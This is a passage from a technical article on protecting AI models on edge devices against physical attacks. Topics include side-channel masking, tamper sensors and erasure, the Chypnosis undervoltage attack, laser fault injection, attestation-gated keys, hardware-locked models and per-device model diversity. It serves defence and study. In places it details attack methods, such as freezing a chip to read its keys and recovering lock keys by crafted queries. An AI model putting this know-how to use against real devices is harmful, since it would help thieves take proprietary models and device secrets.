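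Two of the three chips in the family are available with up to 32 GB of DRAM inside the package. AMD still encrypts this memory, which is cautious, since Lee and colleagues note that some GPU protection schemes treat memory in the package as trusted. To reach the wires, an attacker has to open the package, which takes a laboratory and may destroy the chip. The package might not block an electromagnetic pulse, but tags should reveal any data that the pulse altered in memory.

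All of these claims come from AMD, and ServeTheHome's reporter found that the talk focused more on use cases than on specifications. AMD's product brief lists encryption and error correction for the memory but doesn't mention tags or counters. Error correction is a poor substitute for tags because it normally uses no secret, so an attacker can work out valid check bits. A buyer who needs freshness should ask which memory modes provide it and at what speed.

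### Trusted execution environments

Memory encryption does not protect data from an attacker who has taken over the operating system, because the chip decrypts data for any program that has permission to read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of the processor that even the operating system cannot read or change.

Jetson boards have a trusted execution environment called OP-TEE, which is open-source software based on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors. Nvidia's *OP-TEE* describes how the software divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Linux and ordinary programs, and a secure world, which runs small trusted applications. A program in the normal world can call a trusted application to perform a task, such as unlocking the drive, but it can't read that application's memory.

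The model usually runs in the normal world. Some Nvidia GPUs can run whole AI workloads in a protected mode, and Thor's GPU belongs to a generation that has it. But a reply to the Nvidia forum question *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* suggests that this mode works only on separate graphics cards. If so, an intruder with full control of Linux could probably copy the weights from a running Jetson despite its encrypted drive and memory.

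Oesch and colleagues think a TEE is most useful on an edge device as a gatekeeper that obtains the model's key only after the device has proved what software it is running. Edge TEEs usually have too little memory to hold a whole model. Researchers have therefore tried to protect only part of it:

DarkneTZ places selected layers of a model in TrustZone. This makes it harder for an attacker to find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, but anyone who controls the operating system can copy the other layers.

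**TEESlice** showed that hiding a few layers may not protect a model, even if those layers are essential. Companies often build a private model by adapting a public one, so an attacker can download the public model and use its layers in place of the hidden ones. TEESlice separates the private part from the public part before training, so that the TEE protects the part that is secret. The same objection applies to schemes that encrypt only a model's most important weights, since they also assume that an attacker can't replace what is hidden.

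**Slalom** leaves most of the arithmetic to an ordinary accelerator and has the TEE check the answers. Suppose the accelerator returns C as the product of two matrices, A and B. The TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr, a test that a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the full product.

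Slalom can also hide the input. If the weight is 3 and the input is 5, the TEE might add a random 20 and send 25. The accelerator returns 3 × 25 = 75. The TEE subtracts 3 × 20 = 60, which it worked out in advance, to get 15. The accelerator never receives the 5, but it needs the 3 to do the multiplication. Slalom therefore protects the user's data and the correctness of the result, but not the maker's weights.

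A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers no isolation from physical attacks, because it runs on the same silicon and power supply as everything else. The CLKSCREW attack, which induces faults through power-management software, broke TrustZone.

### Masking

A conventional accelerator has to decrypt the weights before multiplying them, and they then leak through its power use and emissions. Masking splits every sensitive value into random shares that reveal nothing individually. Suppose a chip counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. It can split 13 into 200 and 69, because 200 + 69 = 269, and 269 − 256 = 13. To multiply 13 by 3, it multiplies each share separately and gets 88 and 207, which add up to 295, or 39 after subtracting 256. It chooses new shares for the next inference, so an attacker who averages many measurements of one share learns nothing about the 13.

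Multiplication by a known number is easy to mask, but other steps are not. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, and neither share alone shows whether the original number is negative. Designers can switch to shares that they combine bit by bit with XOR. This makes the sign easier to test, but ordinary arithmetic then takes more computation. Oesch and colleagues add that masking must also cover activation functions and memory transfers, since one unprotected step can reveal the secret.

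Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021) reported an area-delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times for masking, which splits data into random shares, in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*. Area-delay is chip area multiplied by computing time, so doubling both would give an overhead of four times. Their design withstood attacks on single shares over millions of traces. An attacker can still combine measurements of two shares, so the team also shuffled the order of operations to make that harder.

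Designers have reduced the overhead of masking by changing the neural network to suit it. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) trained networks to use arithmetic that wraps around, as in the example above. Their design used 34 percent fewer storage cells and 43 percent fewer logic cells on an FPGA than earlier protected designs. Lee and colleagues describe a stricter kind of masking with three shares, which in its direct form raised an accelerator's energy use 37.9 times. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reduced the increase to 5.5 times, with 64 percent more area, by restricting the weights to powers of two.

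That would still be a lot for a device on battery power. If the accelerator used all the energy, a battery that lasted ten hours would last less than two. Most of these designs were also small, and several used one-bit weights. Lee and colleagues warn that the overheads may be different for larger models with floating-point numbers. For most products, it probably makes more sense to mask only the circuit that decrypts the weights, which is much smaller than a whole accelerator and leaks its key much more readily. AMD says that its Versal chips include countermeasures against power analysis.

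### Hiding, and how it can leak

Hiding makes the leakage harder to locate by obscuring when the chip performs each operation. One method obscures the timing of activation functions. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) puts the method's overhead at 2.8 to 11 percent for a layer of 4,096 neurons, a small fraction of the overhead of masking.

Another method, shuffling, performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order each time the layer runs. If a multiplication can happen at any of 16 moments, an attacker who studies one moment will capture it in only a sixteenth of the traces. The correlation falls to a sixteenth, so by the 28/r² rule the attacker needs 256 times as many traces. An attacker who adds up the measurements from all 16 moments needs only about 16 times as many. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of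 Neural Networks* (2023) notes that shuffling the multiplications doesn't hide the activation function, which an attacker can identify from its timing.

The chip has to compute the random order and keep it secret. Software commonly uses the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose, it divides a random number by the number of items left and keeps the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) identifies a side-channel leak in this division that reveals information about the remainder. An attacker can use that information to reconstruct the order and put the measurements back in sequence.

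*BlackJack* proposes shuffling in hardware. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shuffling algorithm in software but masks its remainder calculation. This version withstood correlation analysis on a common microcontroller running a neural network.

Oesch and colleagues suggest changing the stored weights at every start-up, or even for every inference. In a network that uses ReLU, the device can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the model's answer. For example, an input of 5 gives 60 whether it passes through weights of 3 and then 4, or 6 and then 2. The device can also reorder the neurons in a layer. An attacker would then find it harder to average measurements, because the numbers keep changing.

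The method is limited because scaling never changes a weight's sign, rounding can alter the results slightly, and some other activation functions don't allow it. It is also unclear whether the method would add any protection to masking and shuffling.

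## How does a device detect tampering, and what should it do then?

Secure boot, encryption and masking work the same way whether a camera is mounted on its pole or lying open on a bench. A camera that can detect that it has been removed or opened can erase its keys before the attacker reaches them.

Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device. Tamper resistance makes opening it slow and difficult. Tamper response is what the device does automatically when someone tries to open it.

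A seal, such as a sticker that tears when the lid moves, provides evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose ways to enforce rules on AI chips in data centres. They think evidence is enough where someone can inspect the hardware and misuse doesn't have to be stopped at once. They add that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, though doing so unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard. A seal achieves nothing on a stolen camera, because nobody will inspect it, but it helps when the device comes back, for example if someone takes a camera down overnight, copies its storage and hangs it up again.

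To resist tampering, the maker can pot the circuit board by pouring liquid resin over it and letting it harden. An attacker then has to drill, grind or dissolve the resin and may tear off the parts underneath. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, the US standard for cryptographic equipment allows a tamper-evident material that hides the circuits to be either opaque or translucent to visible light. Potting makes repairs nearly impossible, and on its own it only delays an attacker, so it is most useful if the device responds during the delay.

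### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures | Attack it may reveal | Harmless cause of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case switch | Whether the lid is closed | Opening the enclosure | A repair or a hard knock |
| Light sensor | Light inside a closed case | Opening the enclosure | A cracked casing |
| Conductive mesh | Resistance or capacitance of fine wires around the board | Drilling or cutting | Ageing, damp or heat |
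| Temperature sensor | Temperature and how fast it changes | Chilling the memory for a cold-boot attack | A very cold night |
| Voltage and clock sensors | The power supply and the chip's ticks | Glitching, or stopping the clock | A failing battery |
| Pulse detector | Sudden currents or shifts in circuit timing | Electromagnetic fault injection | A large motor nearby |

A case switch costs very little, but an attacker who has practised on a second-hand unit knows where it is and can cut in from another side. A conductive mesh, a pattern of fine wires wrapped around the board, covers every side. The device keeps measuring the wires' resistance or capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage). A drill that breaks a wire changes both.

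Designers can build sensors inside the chip from ordinary logic. One such sensor is the ring oscillator, a loop of gates that a signal travels around continuously. The signal slows when the voltage drops or the silicon warms up, so counting its circuits of the loop can reveal a voltage glitch or the small hot spot made by a laser. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading many sensors around, each able to trigger the response, so that the rest still work if an attacker disables one.

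Heat limits how tightly a maker can seal a device. Petrie and Aarne must remove up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip from their enclosures, and they consider passing the cooling air through metal foam that blocks any straight path inside. Edge boards give off far less heat, but cameras need a window and medical sensors have to touch a patient, so a mesh around the circuit board is usually more practical than one around the whole product.

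### Detection while the power is off

Tamper sensors need power, so an attacker's obvious first step is to disconnect it. Devices traditionally counter this with a battery that powers both the sensors and a small memory holding the keys. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the circuit erases the memory. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, point out that this protection has to run for the device's life after it leaves the factory, even if the device is on for only a fraction of that time. A battery in a roadside sensor might have to last through ten winters, and if it runs flat, the memory loses the keys just as it would in an attack.

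A device can instead check for tampering the next time it starts. Maringer and Hiller analyse a foil with two layers of electrodes that wraps around the board. Like the memory cells described earlier, the foil is a physically unclonable function, but here the device derives its key from the foil's capacitances. Drilling a large enough hole changes so many of these values that the device derives the wrong key, so its other secrets stay encrypted. Because the hole itself destroys the key, this protection needs no alarm or battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring such enclosures for this reason.

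Weather also changes the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, since the foil must react to a needle but tolerate hot weather. Designers use an error-correcting code to correct the harmless changes, and Maringer and Hiller give target failure rates of one start in a million or one in a billion. For 100,000 devices that each start once a day, those rates mean about 37 failed starts a year or about one every 27 years.

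An error-correcting code that corrects errors caused by heat can also correct some of those caused by a thin needle, which helps the attacker. Maringer and Hiller therefore calculated how many capacitances a foil needs if an attacker destroys some and reads the rest. In a practical scenario, fewer than 459 cannot provide the strength of a 128-bit key. They showed that 1,400 can, even if the attacker still knows most of the values. They also proved that one existing design must either leak part of its key through the stored correction data or be insecure in some other way.

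A running device still needs sensors even if it derives its key from a foil. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas some attacks require a reaction within milliseconds. The foil that Maringer and Hiller describe therefore also has a faster check during operation.

### Why the back of the chip became the weak side

A chip's transistors and wiring are on its front, and its back is plain silicon. The wiring blocks light, and designers can add a protective mesh to it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from copying, notes that the back has no such protection.

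Chip makers' engineers developed the methods for inspecting a chip through its back. According to *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020), they began searching for defects this way because of the growing number of wiring layers on the front. Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. When an infrared laser is aimed at a transistor from behind, the reflection varies with the transistor's voltage, so an engineer or an attacker can read signals without touching a wire.

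Modern packages make this easier. Older ones hold the chip face up, with fine wires running from its edges. In a flip-chip package, common for fast processors, the chip lies face down on tiny balls of solder, with its back towards the heatsink. *Defense-in-Depth* adds that an attacker doesn't need to polish the silicon of a flip-chip before probing it.

A laser can also change data through the back of a chip. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes how Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, attacked a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. The team took a revised version of the chip that fixed several flaws found earlier, permanently disabled its debug port and set its glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity. They then opened the back of the package and used laser pulses to switch the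 port back on, which let them read a secret from the chip's permanent memory.

The glitch detectors monitor the clock and power supply for disturbances. A laser that flips a few bits in one place probably disturbs neither enough to trigger them. Ledger Donjon estimates that the laser equipment costs about $250,000.

### A second die over the back

On 12 November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR (for "tamper-resistant"), a version of its Versal AI Edge chips. According to AMD's press release, published by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, which contains sensors, over the whole back of the main one. AMD says that this protection die shields the back and detects physical attacks, and that the chip will not start if anyone has altered or removed the die.

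AMD calls these the first chips of their type with built-in protection against backside attacks. They also have a sensor for ageing memory cells and a second glitch detector, which AMD says catches glitches that hit two supply voltages at once. The ageing sensor is probably meant to counter attacks like the one mentioned earlier, in which researchers recovered a secret from the imprint it had left in memory. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data centre networking and financial technology.

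This is much better than AMD's advice to owners of its 7-series chips, which was to keep attackers away from them. But AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. Customers can start designing now with standard chips that fit the same circuit board, but those chips lack the protection die. Until samples arrive, outsiders can't test the die by attacking it, and all claims about how well it works come from AMD.

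They should test the connection between the two dies, because AMD has had trouble there before. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* concerns older products with several dies in one package. The chips treated the links between dies as internal, so an attacker who took the package apart could read the unencrypted configuration from those links. AMD published a mitigation that it believes is effective. Versal TR joins its dies differently and may not share the flaw, but a tester should check whether someone could separate the dies and imitate the signals of an intact protection die.

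The press release also does not explain what happens if an attack begins while the chip is running. Refusing to start protects a device that is switched off, but a running chip has already decrypted its secrets and has to erase them. Research on other AMD chips has shown how erasure can fail.

### Chypnosis

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who lowers a chip's supply voltage very quickly can prevent it from responding to an attack it has detected. Designers had assumed that a chip which detects an attack will also carry out its response.

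Transistors need a certain voltage to switch, but memory cells can hold their contents at a somewhat lower one. Between the two levels, the chip's clock stops and its data stays in place. Erasing a register normally means overwriting it, which requires a clock tick. When Mitard and colleagues tested published clock sensors on AMD chips, the sensors raised the alarm correctly, but the clock stopped before the secret could be overwritten. The chips' built-in voltage sensors failed even earlier, because the voltage fell faster than they could measure and report it.

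The attacker then has unlimited time to read the frozen data, either with a laser through the back of the chip or by sending radio waves into its power wiring and measuring the reflections, which vary slightly with the contents of the registers. Masking gives little protection because it relies on random shares changing between measurements, and in a frozen chip they don't change. The researchers recovered one byte of a masked AES key this way and expect that repeating the procedure would recover the rest.

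They tested three FPGAs, AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7 and Microchip's PolarFire SoC. They also bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, running on an AMD chip. The attacker must be able to take over the chip's power supply, modify the circuit board and practise on an identical device. The laser method needs expensive equipment, but Mitard and colleagues say attackers can typically rent it for a few hundred dollars an hour.

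It is unclear how far the result extends to fixed-function chips such as the Jetson's SoC. Some of the sensors that failed were fixed circuits, which suggests the problem isn't confined to FPGAs. But Mitard and colleagues note that FPGAs have larger internal capacitances, which may make them more vulnerable.

The researchers also built a fix. Many memory cells have a separate reset input that works without a clock, and it still worked at the reduced voltage. However, resetting a whole register to zero would flip only the bits that were ones, and the burst of current would reveal how many there were. To prevent this, their design stores each secret bit in one cell and its opposite in another. One of the two cells resets to 0 and the other to 1, and a random choice made in advance decides which one holds the bit.

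| Secret bit | Random choice | Cells before | Cells after reset | Bits flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

Whichever value the secret has, no bits flip half the time and two bits flip the other half, so an attacker can't infer the secret from the current. The design stopped the attack on both makers' chips. On a small AES circuit, the clock sensor and the paired cells together raised power use by 23 percent, lowered the top speed by 23 percent and nearly tripled the logic. Most of the extra power and logic came from the original clock sensor.

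A maker can also protect the power supply. The first version of *Chypnosis* (2025) suggests running the chip's supply voltage through the inner layers of the circuit board, where an attacker would have to drill to reach it, or using an enclosure that erases the secrets before anyone reaches the supply.

AMD replied on 18 September 2025 with security bulletin SB-8018, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*. It lists the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 as affected and recommends a clock monitor with a clock-free reset to customers who consider the attack relevant. AMD believes this defense can work but has not confirmed it. Microchip's *Chypnosis* (2025) gives the same advice for the PolarFire SoC. It rates theft of the keys that protect the chip's configuration as extremely unlikely because the chip uses them only during programming, usually in a trusted place.

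When AMD last revised the bulletin, in December 2025, it was still investigating a dozen other product groups, including Versal chips. Versal TR is built on a Versal design. Its extra glitch detector may pick up a falling voltage sooner, but the clock sensors in the experiment detected it too. A buyer should ask AMD whether Versal TR can erase its keys after its clock has stopped.

### Log, lock, erase or destroy

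| Response | What it protects | Cost of a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the event and alert the owner | Nothing on the device itself | Someone has to check |
| Lock the device | Its functions and ports, but not data that an attacker reads directly from the hardware | A remote unlock or a service visit |
| Erase the keys | Everything encrypted with them | Loading new keys, often in a workshop |
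| Destroy the chip | Its secrets, and the chip itself from reuse | A new device |

A device can easily log tampering and alert its owner, but a thief can block the radio before the alert gets out. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead that each device regularly report that all is well, and that the owner investigate any that stop reporting. This works in a data centre with a reliable network, but street cameras on a patchy mobile connection would often miss reports even when nobody had tampered with them.

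Zeroization, the immediate erasure of keys and other secrets, is usually the best response for a device that holds a valuable model. The chip can wipe a 256-bit (32-byte) key almost instantly, whereas overwriting a gigabyte of weights could take seconds. The weights become unreadable as soon as their key is gone, but only if the device has encrypted every copy, including the one in DRAM. The device must also erase the key that encrypts the DRAM.

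Destroying the chip makes sense mainly if the attacker wants to use the hardware. Petrie and Aarne address this case, in which a government might remove the monitoring from its AI chips and keep using them. Their options include a deliberate voltage surge and a large number of one-way fuses spread through the chip. A thief who wants the model in a camera gains little from the camera's processor once the keys are gone, so the maker of an ordinary edge device has little reason to take on the cost and hazard.

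A device that has to keep working can sometimes move its secrets. Mitard and colleagues cite designs in which an FPGA rearranges its circuits during an attack, so that a laser aimed at a register's old location misses it.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a maker has 100,000 devices in the field and attackers open 20 of them each year. The sensors detect 95 percent of attacks and give one false alarm per 1,000 device-years (all invented figures). In a year the maker gets

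20 × 0.95 = 19 true alarms

100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 false alarms

Only 19 of the 119 alarms, or 16 percent, are real. Erasing the keys at every alarm would disable about five honest owners' devices for each attacker stopped. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one per 5,300 device-years for half the alarms to be real.

Whether erasing is still worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If restoring a device costs $300, the false alarms cost $30,000 a year, so erasure is worthwhile if each attack it stops would have done more than about $1,580 of damage. An attack on a camera that holds a unique key and a few seconds of video might not do that much.

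The maker could require two sensors to agree before raising an alarm. If each detects 95 percent of attacks independently, together they detect about 90 percent, or 18 of the 20. If only one false alarm in ten sets off both, false alarms fall to 10, and 64 percent of alarms are then real. False alarms fall by less if both sensors react to the same heatwave. Requiring agreement also lets an attacker prevent an alarm by disabling either sensor.

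Alarms from the same sensors would be far more trustworthy on a battlefield. If an army flies 1,000 drones for a month each and the enemy captures 200, it can expect 190 true alarms and about 0.08 false ones. Automatic erasure is therefore right for a drone, even though it would be reckless in a doorbell.

Missed attacks matter most when all devices share a secret. With 20 attacks a year and 95 percent detection, the chance that at least one goes undetected is

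1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If every device carries the same model, and each attack succeeds unless the sensors catch it, a thief therefore has about a 64 percent chance of getting the model within a year. Tamper response protects secrets unique to each device much better than a secret they all share.

### Triggering erasure on purpose

An attacker may want the device to erase itself. Someone who cools a heart monitor until its temperature sensor triggers an erasure gets no data, but the patient may lose the use of the monitor. The tamper response then protects confidentiality but sacrifices availability, which matters far more for a heart monitor.

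An attacker close enough to trigger erasure by chilling a monitor could also smash it, so erasure adds a new danger mainly when it can be triggered from a distance, on many devices at once, or without leaving a mark. An electromagnetic pulse from the next room might trigger it, and the hospital would probably blame a faulty device.

A heart monitor is safest when its vital function doesn't depend on a secret. After detecting tampering, the device could erase the key to its proprietary model and keep a simple rule that sounds an alarm when the pulse is too slow or too fast. It should also alert the staff immediately, because the rule will miss problems that the model would have caught.

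Before launch, people can handle a satellite in factories and during transport, and engineers can reload its keys after a false alarm. In orbit, hardly anyone can reach it, but radiation may set off a tamper sensor, and erasing the keys could end the mission. The operator could therefore switch off automatic erasure after launch, or keep a separate, well-protected recovery key on board so that the ground station can send new keys. An attacker who extracted the recovery key before launch could take over the satellite, so that key needs at least as much protection as the others.

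A car that erases the keys to its driving model at 120 km/h could cause a crash, so it ought to hand control to the driver or stop safely first. But a thief who has removed the car's computer can exploit this delay by feeding it false speed signals, which postpone the erasure for as long as the attack takes. The maker could limit the delay to a few minutes, which is long enough to pull over but too short for most laboratory attacks.

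## What limits the damage once one device has been opened?

Tamper sensors miss some attacks, and many devices have no sensors at all. Oesch and colleagues therefore advise makers to assume that an attacker with enough resources will extract something from a captured device. It may be an encrypted file, the usable weights, or a substitute model trained on the device's answers. Makers can still reduce its value to the attacker, mainly by making it useless on other hardware or against other devices.

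### Keys that open only one device

To protect a model across a fleet, the maker can encrypt it once with a 32-byte model key, then encrypt that key separately for each device, using a secret that only that device holds. For 10,000 devices, the encrypted keys total 320 kB, whereas encrypting a 1 GB model separately for each device would produce 10,000 GB of files. But every running device decrypts the same model key, so an attacker who extracts it from one device can publish it, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can then open it.

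Each device also needs its own credentials for the maker's servers, and these should permit very little. A camera has to upload its own images and fetch updates, but it does not need to read other cameras' footage. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign software for the fleet.

If a device is stolen, the maker can revoke its credentials so that the servers stop accepting them. This cuts the thief off from future updates and keys, but it can't take back weights the thief already has. Revocation is therefore more useful to a maker that replaces its model every month than to one that ships the same model for ten years.

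The maker also has to find out about the theft. Police in Winona may have taken three days to notice that eight cameras were gone, and nobody reports it when a buyer opens a second-hand unit at home. Credentials that expire after a week unless the device renews them help against a thief who keeps the device offline, but not against one who reconnects it.

### A model key only after a check

The maker can go further and not leave the model key on the device at all. In attestation-gated delivery, the device has to prove what state it is in before it receives the key:

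1. The maker's server sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The device's root of trust signs a statement containing the nonce and hashes of the software that the device started.
3. The server checks the signature and the nonce, compares the hashes with a list of approved versions, and looks up whether the device has been revoked.
4. If everything is in order, the server sends the model key, encrypted so that only the device's TEE can read it.

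The nonce prevents an attacker from recording a good statement and sending it again after changing the software.

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a standard format for such statements. The standard comes from the IETF, the body responsible for most internet protocols. Besides its software, a device can report its location, how long it has been running, how many times it has started, and whether its debug port is open. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, requires the nonce and the debug status in its own version.

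With this arrangement, a camera that loses power when a thief saws down its pole holds only an encrypted model. To get the key, the thief has to connect the camera to the maker's server before anyone revokes the camera's access. However, the owner's camera also needs a connection after every power cut. Storing the key on the device for a few days would let it restart offline during that time, but would also let a thief decrypt the model without contacting the server.

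The check also covers only what the root of trust measures. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring the processor does not verify an accelerator attached to it. A genuine device running approved software passes even if an attacker has it on a bench with a probe over the chip.

### Leaving the best model on a server

A maker can keep its better model on a server so that opening the device doesn't expose it. For example, a camera can run a small model that only detects vehicles and send cropped images to the server. Revoking the camera's credentials then ends all of a thief's access to the better model. Until then, the server can limit the number of queries.

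Processing data off the device adds delay and makes the device dependent on the network. A car at 120 km/h travels 3.3 metres while waiting 100 milliseconds for an answer, and 67 metres during a two-second gap in the connection. That may be acceptable for choosing a route but not for braking. A camera that streams all its video at 4 megabits per second uploads about 43 GB a day, so it makes sense to send only selected images. The privacy and legal objections to sending data off the device also apply here.

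This is probably the best protection for a model whose answers are not urgent. It does not help a drone under radio jamming, which loses its connection when it most needs the model.

### Models that need a particular chip

If the model has to be on the device, the maker can try to tie it to the hardware. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposed the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which works properly only on a chip that contains a secret key. Each bit of the key controls one neuron. The neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and if its key bit is 1, the chip flips the sign of the sum before applying the activation function. With ReLU, a sum of 5 gives an output of 5 if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, the sum becomes −5 and the output is 0.

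The maker trains the model with the key in place, so the weights work properly only with that key. In the original experiments, running a model without authorisation cut its accuracy by 73 to 80 percent. The advantage over encrypting the file is that the chip never needs to put an unlocked copy of the weights in DRAM, so someone who reads the memory gets only the locked version.

The main objection is that an attacker can work out the key without reading it. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues) assumes an attacker who has the locked weights and a working device, and who can choose inputs and see the output scores. For each locked neuron, the attacker uses the weights to calculate an input that makes the neuron's sum exactly zero, then changes that input slightly so that this sum moves while the others in its layer stay the same. Because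 ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the device's output changes only when the sum moves in one of the two directions. The key bit is 0 if the output changes when the sum rises, and 1 if it changes when the sum falls.

The attacker repeats this layer by layer. For neurons where no suitable change of input exists, Li and colleagues treated the key bits as unknown numbers, trained them to match the device's answers, and checked and corrected the result. They recovered every key bit in all 12 tests, using between 156 and 122,744 queries per test. A camera that processes 30 images per second would answer 122,744 queries in a little over an hour.

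Their results also show that a lock can be too small to stop a thief from using a stolen model without the correct key. Wrong keys cut the accuracy of a small network from 98.1 percent to as little as 7.5 percent. But with a wrong 196-bit key, the accuracy of ResNet, a larger image classifier, fell only from 95.2 to 94.9 percent, probably because the key covered such a small share of its neurons.

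A device that reports only a label, without scores, would be harder to attack this way. Li and colleagues expect other locks of this type to fail too. They suggest building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic units instead, but left that for future work.

Other schemes use a key differently. *Preventing DNN Model IP Theft via Hardware Obfuscation* (Goldstein, Patil and colleagues, 2021) scrambles a finished model, which avoids the special training that HPNN requires, and proposes encrypting the memory as well. The Austrian research centre SCCH (2024) binds a model to one machine through a physically unclonable function. It warns that fine-tuning is a major threat to partly encrypted models, since a thief with some training data may be able to repair the damaged part. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) uses hardware that runs only models carrying that device's own mark. This keeps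 other models off the device but does not by itself stop anyone from running the maker's model elsewhere.

None of these locks stops an attacker from simply using the captured device, or from training a substitute on its answers.

### A different model in every device

Defenders have neglected the danger that adversarial examples developed on one captured device will work against the whole fleet. Among the 71 studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers did. An obvious remedy is to give every device a slightly different model.

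The main objection is that models with different weights can still share weaknesses. Two models trained on the same images learn much the same boundary between "person" and "nobody", so an altered image that crosses the boundary in one often crosses it in the other. Researchers have trained groups of models to fail differently, but Oesch and colleagues note that those methods were designed for models that vote together. It is an open question whether the methods protect a fleet in which each device runs only one of the models.

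Two defences from October 2026 aim to protect the whole fleet. Zhang and colleagues, who described the threat to phone apps, propose VeilNN, which makes many versions of one trained model. It adds neurons whose effects cancel out, splits and merges layers, and then alters the weights enough to move the boundary between categories. As attacks grew stronger, the share that VeilNN blocked fell from 57 to 35 percent, compared with a fall from 44 to 30 percent when the model was retrained for each device. At the recommended settings, VeilNN's versions differed from the original by about 3 percent on the normal task.

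*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, proposes a simpler method called BMO. It treats the weights going into a neuron as an arrow, keeps the arrow's length, and adds random noise to its direction. The maker can do this in one quick computation per device. BMO blocked 69 percent of attacks on average, compared with 22 percent for the best alternative, and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors BMO because it leaves out retraining, the strongest rival in the VeilNN experiments.

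Both defences weaken badly if the attacker gets the original model from which the maker derived the versions:

| Attacker's knowledge | VeilNN: attacks that succeed | BMO: attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model from one captured device | 46% | 24% |
| The original model | 80% | At least 54% |

(The figures for VeilNN and for BMO's first row are for a noise setting of 0.6. BMO's second row gives the result at its maximum noise.)

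An attacker may be able to approximate the original model without stealing it, by averaging the weights of models from several captured devices. If each device carries the original plus its own random noise, averaging n models shrinks the noise by a factor of about √n, so 25 devices would leave about a fifth of it. VeilNN's changes to the layers are meant to prevent such simple averaging. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report how protection declines as more devices are captured, but neither paper does this.

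Even a partial defence can be useful. Suppose an intruder wearing a jacket with an altered pattern has to get past five cameras, and the pattern fools each one 46 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, it would fool all five only about 2 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because a pattern that fools two of the cameras is more likely to fool a third.

The main drawback of diversity is the extra testing. The maker has to validate and update thousands of models instead of one, which would be especially awkward for a medical device. Diversity also doesn't protect the model as intellectual property, because a competitor who extracts any one version has a working copy.

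### Weights that keep changing

A device can also keep reordering and rescaling its own weights, the side-channel defence mentioned earlier. To see exactly why the output stays the same, take a hidden layer with ReLU and the layer after it:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

z = Vh + c

Here x is the input, W and V are the two layers' weights, b and c are constants called biases, and z is the output. The device picks a random permutation P, which reorders the neurons, and a diagonal matrix D of random positive numbers, which scales them. It then replaces the stored values with

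W' = DPW, b' = DPb, V' = VPᵀD⁻¹

Pᵀ undoes the reordering and D⁻¹ undoes the scaling. ReLU preserves positive scaling, because doubling a neuron's sum doubles its output whether the sum is positive or negative. The hidden layer therefore produces DPh instead of h, and the next layer computes VPᵀD⁻¹DPh, which equals Vh.

For a layer with two neurons, let the input be 2 and c be 1. The device swaps the neurons, then multiplies the one now in first place by 2 and the one now in second place by 4.

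| | Original | Transformed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights into the neurons | 3 and 5 | 10 and 12 |
| Biases | 1 and −4 | −8 and 4 |
| Neuron outputs | 7 and 6 | 12 and 28 |
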